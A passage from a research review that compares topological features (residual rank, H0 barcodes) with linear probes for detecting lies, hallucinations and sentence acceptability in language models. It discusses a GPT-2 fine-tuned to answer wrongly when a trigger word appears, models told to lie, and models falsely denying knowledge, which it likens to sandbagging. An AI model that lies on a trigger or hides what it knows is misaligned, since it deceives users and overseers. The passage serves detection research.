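The first experiment compared two kinds of fine-tuned GPT-2. One answered correctly unless the question contained a trigger word, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other, which Nyoma calls a naive liar, learned only the wrong answers. In the smaller GPT-2, average residual rank was 0.165 for triggered wrong answers, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for correct answers. Because both models give the same wrong answers, Nyoma concludes that the higher value reflects a conflict with the model's knowledge.

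The trigger text is a simpler explanation. The two conditions with nearly equal values used the same form of question, and only the triggered questions contained extra text. Residual rank rises with the number of tokens, and the effect is strong in short prompts. If all the singular values were equal, 11 tokens would give 3/11, or 0.27, and 14 tokens would give 6/14, or 0.43. Adding the trigger to questions for an unmodified GPT-2 would test this.

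Nyoma then asked each of three ordinary chat models to give false answers as part of a story, using questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly.

| Model | Honest answers | Instructed lies | Hallucinations | Pairs in which the lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

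The lie also scored higher in all 24 pairs for Qwen2.5 7B and all 11 for Phi-3-mini when the models invented their own false answers to win a bluffing game.

These perfect results depend on paired answers. The method receives an honest answer and a lie about the same fact, and picks the one with the higher residual rank. It needs no labels, but it assumes that exactly one of the two is a lie. A monitor usually sees only one answer, so it has nothing to compare it with.

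Without pairs, residual rank can fail to distinguish lying from uncertainty. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5 1.5B, hallucinations averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176, so a high value could mean that the question was hard. Residual rank separated lies from hallucinations better in the two larger models, and perfectly in Phi-3-mini. Nyoma interprets this as evidence that separation improves with capability, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

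Prompt length is a concern here too, because the story instructions made the lying prompts longer. Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts for Qwen2.5 1.5B by repeating the word "Note:" until the token counts matched. Their average score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, well below the 0.238 for lies, and the lie scored higher in all 20 pairs. But repeated words probably produce similar activations, which add few new directions. Varied text of the same length would be a stricter control.

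Nyoma's linear probe did just as well. When trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), it reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the story instructions, which were the same for all the lies. Even so, the experiments give no reason to prefer residual rank when labelled examples are available.

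### Lies about known facts

Other researchers have studied the geometry of lying without topology. *Representations in Motion* (2026) tracks average activations across layers and finds that they follow distinct paths in its experimental conditions, for both explicit and implicit lying. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that deceptive answers change more often than honest ones when the experimenter rewords the question, resamples the answer or adds noise to the activations. It suggests that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of activation space. H0 bars might reveal those regions if they were disconnected from one another, but instability alone doesn't show that they are.

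Suitable data for a topological test already exist. Cooney and colleagues released about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, generated under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A barcode classifier could treat the tokens of each answer as a point cloud, and a linear probe could classify the same answers. Testing both on system prompts absent from training would help show whether either had merely learned to recognise the instructions.

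Denials of knowledge would be a harder test, and closer to sandbagging. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though they have been shown to know them. One probe ranked these lies well but caught none at its chosen cut-off. Directions based on deceptive role-play responded more to the wording of a reply than to whether the model knew the answer. The paper proposes measuring knowledge separately, by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. A barcode classifier would face the same difficulty with wording, since a false "I don't know" can use the same words as an honest one.

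## Topological features against simpler statistics

When barcodes separate two kinds of input, a simpler property of the same data might separate them just as well. AlMarri (2026) tested this on BERT in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*. Features from H0 barcodes did no better than plain statistics of the same attention weights, and probably did worse. Judging whether sentences are acceptable English, the task used, does not require recalling facts, but few studies have compared the two kinds of feature so directly.

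### The same sentences, three classifiers

The sentences come from CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which collects examples and judgments from the linguistics literature. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable and "Maryann should leaving" is not.

AlMarri used a BERT model fine-tuned on this task. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so every sentence produces 144 attention graphs. BERT's tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which gives each pair of tokens two weights. AlMarri set the distance between them to 1 minus the average of the two weights, then summarised each graph's finite H0 bars with ten numbers: the mean, standard deviation, five quantiles, maximum, total and entropy. That makes 1,440 features per sentence.

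The competing classifier used four plain statistics per head, or 576 in all:

- the average entropy of a token's attention weights, which is high when attention is spread evenly
- the average weight that a token gives itself
- the average of each token's largest weight
- the average difference between the two weights of a pair

Both classifiers were logistic regressions trained on the same 8,517 sentences with the same settings. AlMarri tested them on 521 in-domain sentences and on 497 out-of-domain sentences from six other linguistic sources.

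About 68% of the out-of-domain sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepts everything is 68% accurate. AlMarri therefore relied on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the predicted and true labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing averages 0. A classifier that accepts every sentence would make the formula divide by zero, so its score is set to 0 by convention. On out-of-domain sentences, BERT accepted 309 of the 339 acceptable ones and rejected 94 of the 158 unacceptable ones, so its MCC is (309 × 94 − 64 × 30) / √(373 × 339 × 158 × 124)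 = 0.545.

| Classifier | In-domain MCC (95% interval) | Out-of-domain MCC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
| Attention statistics | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
| BERT itself | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |

The intervals overlap, but all three classifiers labelled the same sentences, so the differences between their scores are more informative. Out of domain, H0 scored 0.107 below BERT (interval 0.041 to 0.174 below) and 0.070 below the attention statistics (interval 0.140 below to 0.001 above). The statistics may be only slightly better than H0, but a useful advantage for H0 looks unlikely. In domain, neither difference could be distinguished from zero.

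These intervals treat the sentences as independent, although sentences from the same linguistic source tend to resemble each other. BERT's MCC ranged from 0.104 to 0.711 across the six out-of-domain sources, and one source supplied 210 of the 497 sentences. When AlMarri resampled whole sources instead of sentences, BERT's interval widened to 0.290–0.673, about 2.4 times its previous width. If the interval for the gap between H0 and BERT widened by the same factor, it would include zero. It might widen less, since a hard source is probably hard for both classifiers.

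AlMarri could not check this, because the records contain BERT's individual predictions but only summary scores for the two feature classifiers, so nobody can recalculate those scores. The study also covers one small model, trained once for a single pass through one English dataset, and it leaves out loops. The same settings may not have suited both classifiers equally. The H0 classifier had 2.5 times as many features, many of them closely related, and a stronger penalty on large weights might have helped it.

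### Token count survives in the barcode

AlMarri also proves that the H0 features contain the exact length of the sentence. A sentence with n tokens has n − 1 finite H0 bars. Their mean is the total persistence divided by n − 1, so dividing the total by the mean gives n − 1, and

n = 1 + total persistence / mean death

For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the first section, the total bar length is 7 and the mean is 7/3. Dividing the total by the mean gives 3 bars, and adding 1 gives 4 points. The formula works unless every bar has length zero. Rescaling each feature before training doesn't remove this information, because the rescaling can be reversed.

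Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of features, so it can't divide one by another as this formula requires. The division may be unnecessary, because total persistence and entropy usually grow with length. If each of n tokens spreads its attention evenly, each of the n − 1 bars has length 1 − 1/n, so the total persistence is (n − 1)²/n and the entropy is ln(n − 1). Going from 11 tokens to 16 raises the total from 9.1 to 14.1 and the entropy from 2.30 to 2.71.

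Length probably does not explain much of the H0 score on CoLA. AlMarri trained one classifier on the number of tokens and another on the number of words, the number of characters and the average word length. Both labelled every sentence acceptable, which gives an MCC of 0. A weak effect is still possible, because about 70% of the training sentences are acceptable and length would have to lower a sentence's estimated probability of being acceptable below 50% to change its label. AUROC would have been a more sensitive test because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Length could matter much more on other tasks, such as recognising clarified questions, which TIPS has to do.

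### Direction is lost

Averaging the two weights of each pair discards information about direction. Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, each give a weight of 1/3 to every token, including themselves. Every pairwise distance is then 2/3, so both finite H0 bars have length 2/3.

If we now move 0.1 of A's attention from C to B, 0.1 of B's from A to C, and 0.1 of C's from B to A, each token's weights still add up to 1. Attention is now stronger from A to B, B to C, and C to A than in the reverse directions. A gives B a weight of 0.433 and B gives A 0.233, which again average 1/3. The other two pairs have the same average, so the distances and the barcode don't change, but the asymmetry statistic rises from 0 to 0.133.

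Averaging the two weights of a pair hides any change that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, provided that each token's weights still add up to 1. AlMarri does not claim that this caused the lower H0 score. Retraining the competing classifier without its asymmetry statistic would help test that explanation.

The problem does not affect most current language models, because their tokens cannot attend to later ones. Each pair of tokens has only one nonzero attention weight, so there is nothing to average. Detectors such as TOHA therefore lose no directional information at this step.

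### Earlier results on the same task

Two earlier papers report that topological features improve acceptability judgments. In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression on features from fine-tuned BERT's attention graphs. In *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023) added two graph features: the largest number of edges that share no tokens, and whether every cycle of four or more edges has a shortcut across it. The table gives the MCC for English, first of BERT and then of the features.

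| Study | Features | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | Mean H0 death only | 0.580; 0.635 | 0.536; 0.542 |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | All features | 0.580; 0.725 | 0.536; 0.565 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | All features and the two new ones | 0.634; 0.726 | 0.561; 0.556 |
| AlMarri | H0 features | 0.599; 0.585 | 0.545; 0.438 |
| AlMarri | Attention statistics | 0.599; 0.639 | 0.545; 0.508 |

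The large gains are all in domain. Out of domain, the best gain is 0.029, and Proskurina and colleagues' features did slightly worse than BERT. On a separate out-of-domain test set, their features scored 0.469 and BERT scored 0.509. They also chose their classifier's settings to maximise the in-domain score, which makes that score optimistic.

The three papers' scores are not directly comparable. The full feature sets in the two earlier papers include the numbers of edges and cycles and measures of how closely attention follows simple patterns, such as attending to the next token. Many of these features are not strictly topological, and only some come from H0. Cherniavskii and colleagues also used the larger of each pair's two weights instead of the average, and fine-tuned BERT for four passes through the data instead of one. Their evaluation set includes sentences that AlMarri removed because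 they also appeared in the training data, appeared twice or had conflicting labels.

Neither earlier paper compares its features with a classifier trained only on plain attention statistics. Beating BERT shows that attention contains useful information, but not that topology is needed to extract it. AlMarri's plain statistics also scored 0.040 higher than BERT in domain, though this difference could be due to chance.

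Length also played some part in the earlier results. When Cherniavskii and colleagues reduced their features to principal components, one of the six most influential components was the number of tokens, though it had less than a tenth of the influence of the strongest.

Their best evidence for topology comes from a different test, in which the classifier picks the acceptable sentence from a nearly identical pair, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". The pairing controls for topic and usually for length. Their rule picks the sentence whose attention graph has the lower mean H0 death, which means its spanning tree has stronger links on average. Applied to a group of selected attention heads in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the rule was right for 87.8% of pairs. Human annotators were right for 88.6%, and comparing the probabilities that RoBERTa gives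 the two sentences was right for 85.4%.

Selecting the heads required labelled pairs, which the probability method does not use. Letting all 144 heads vote reduced the accuracy to 74.3%. The 87.8% accuracy is also the best of five runs. Applying the same head selection to an ordinary statistic, such as the average largest weight, would show whether the spanning tree matters.

### What a fair test would require

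A fair test of whether topology detects wrong answers better than a linear probe would give both methods the same answers and the same training labels. Each method should use the layer that works best for it on separate validation data. Repeating the test with 50, 100 and 1,000 labels would show whether one method is better with few labels and the other with many. Each method would produce one score per answer. If the topological method needs a cloud of many answers, the probe's scores should be pooled over the same cloud.

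The probe should receive the full activation. Limiting it to seven coordinates would match the seven numbers in the barcode summary, but someone who wants to detect errors has no reason to accept that limit.

The test also needs one classifier trained only on length and another trained only on spread. The length classifier should have a separate weight for each number of tokens, so that it can learn any relationship, not just a steady rise or fall. The spread classifier could use total variance and the average distance to the nearest neighbour. If the method uses attention graphs, the average largest attention weight would be a suitable equivalent. Dividing a score by length is not enough. Bazarova and colleagues divide TOHA's score by the number of response tokens, yet TOHA still detects hallucinations less well in one-word answers than in longer ones.

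Every method should be tested on questions from topics it was not trained on, and there should be many topics, since AlMarri's resampling shows how much a result can depend on a few sources. Bazarova and colleagues, using Mistral 7B, chose TOHA's heads on one dataset and applied them to others. Accuracy on the two sets of summaries did not change significantly, but it was already low, and they did not run the same test on a linear probe.

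Researchers should report the average and variation across all their runs. They should also fix their settings before looking at the test data, because small choices can change the results. When Samaga and colleagues varied the share of attention weights that HalluZig keeps as edges, the AUROC of its persistent-entropy version ranged from 0.67 to 0.75.

The last step is to test whether combining the probe with the topological features beats the probe alone. Adding a weaker detector can still improve the result. Suppose the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart for the probe and 1 apart for the topological method, giving AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.76. If the two methods' errors are independent, the best combination separates the averages by √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the topological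 score is only a noisier copy of the probe's score, the AUROC stays at 0.86.

The combined model should learn from probe scores for answers that the probe was not trained on. Otherwise the probe will look better than it is, and the model will give the topological features too little weight. A second combined model, with length and spread in place of the topological features, would show whether any improvement requires barcodes.

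### How the existing studies compare

The table rates seven studies on these requirements. "Partly" means a study meets a requirement for only some of its models, datasets or methods, or in a weaker form.

| Study | Same inputs and labels | One score per input | Probe on full activation | Length and spread controls | Held-out topics | All runs reported | Combined with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
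| Bazarova and colleagues (TOHA) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Samaga and colleagues (HalluZig) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Jiang and colleagues (TIPS) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fay and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
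| AlMarri | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

The three acceptability studies are marked "partly" for the probe because BERT's own classifier uses only a vector from the last layer, and a probe at an earlier layer might do better. AlMarri is marked "no" for runs because each set of features has only one recorded run.

None of the seven studies meets every requirement, and none combines topological features with an activation probe. The comparisons by Yin and colleagues and by Binkowski and colleagues, described earlier, don't meet all the requirements either. Voronkova and colleagues came closest to the combined model, since adding topology to self-attention usually improved their code detector. But self-attention is a much weaker baseline than a full activation, so their result does not show whether topology would improve a good probe.
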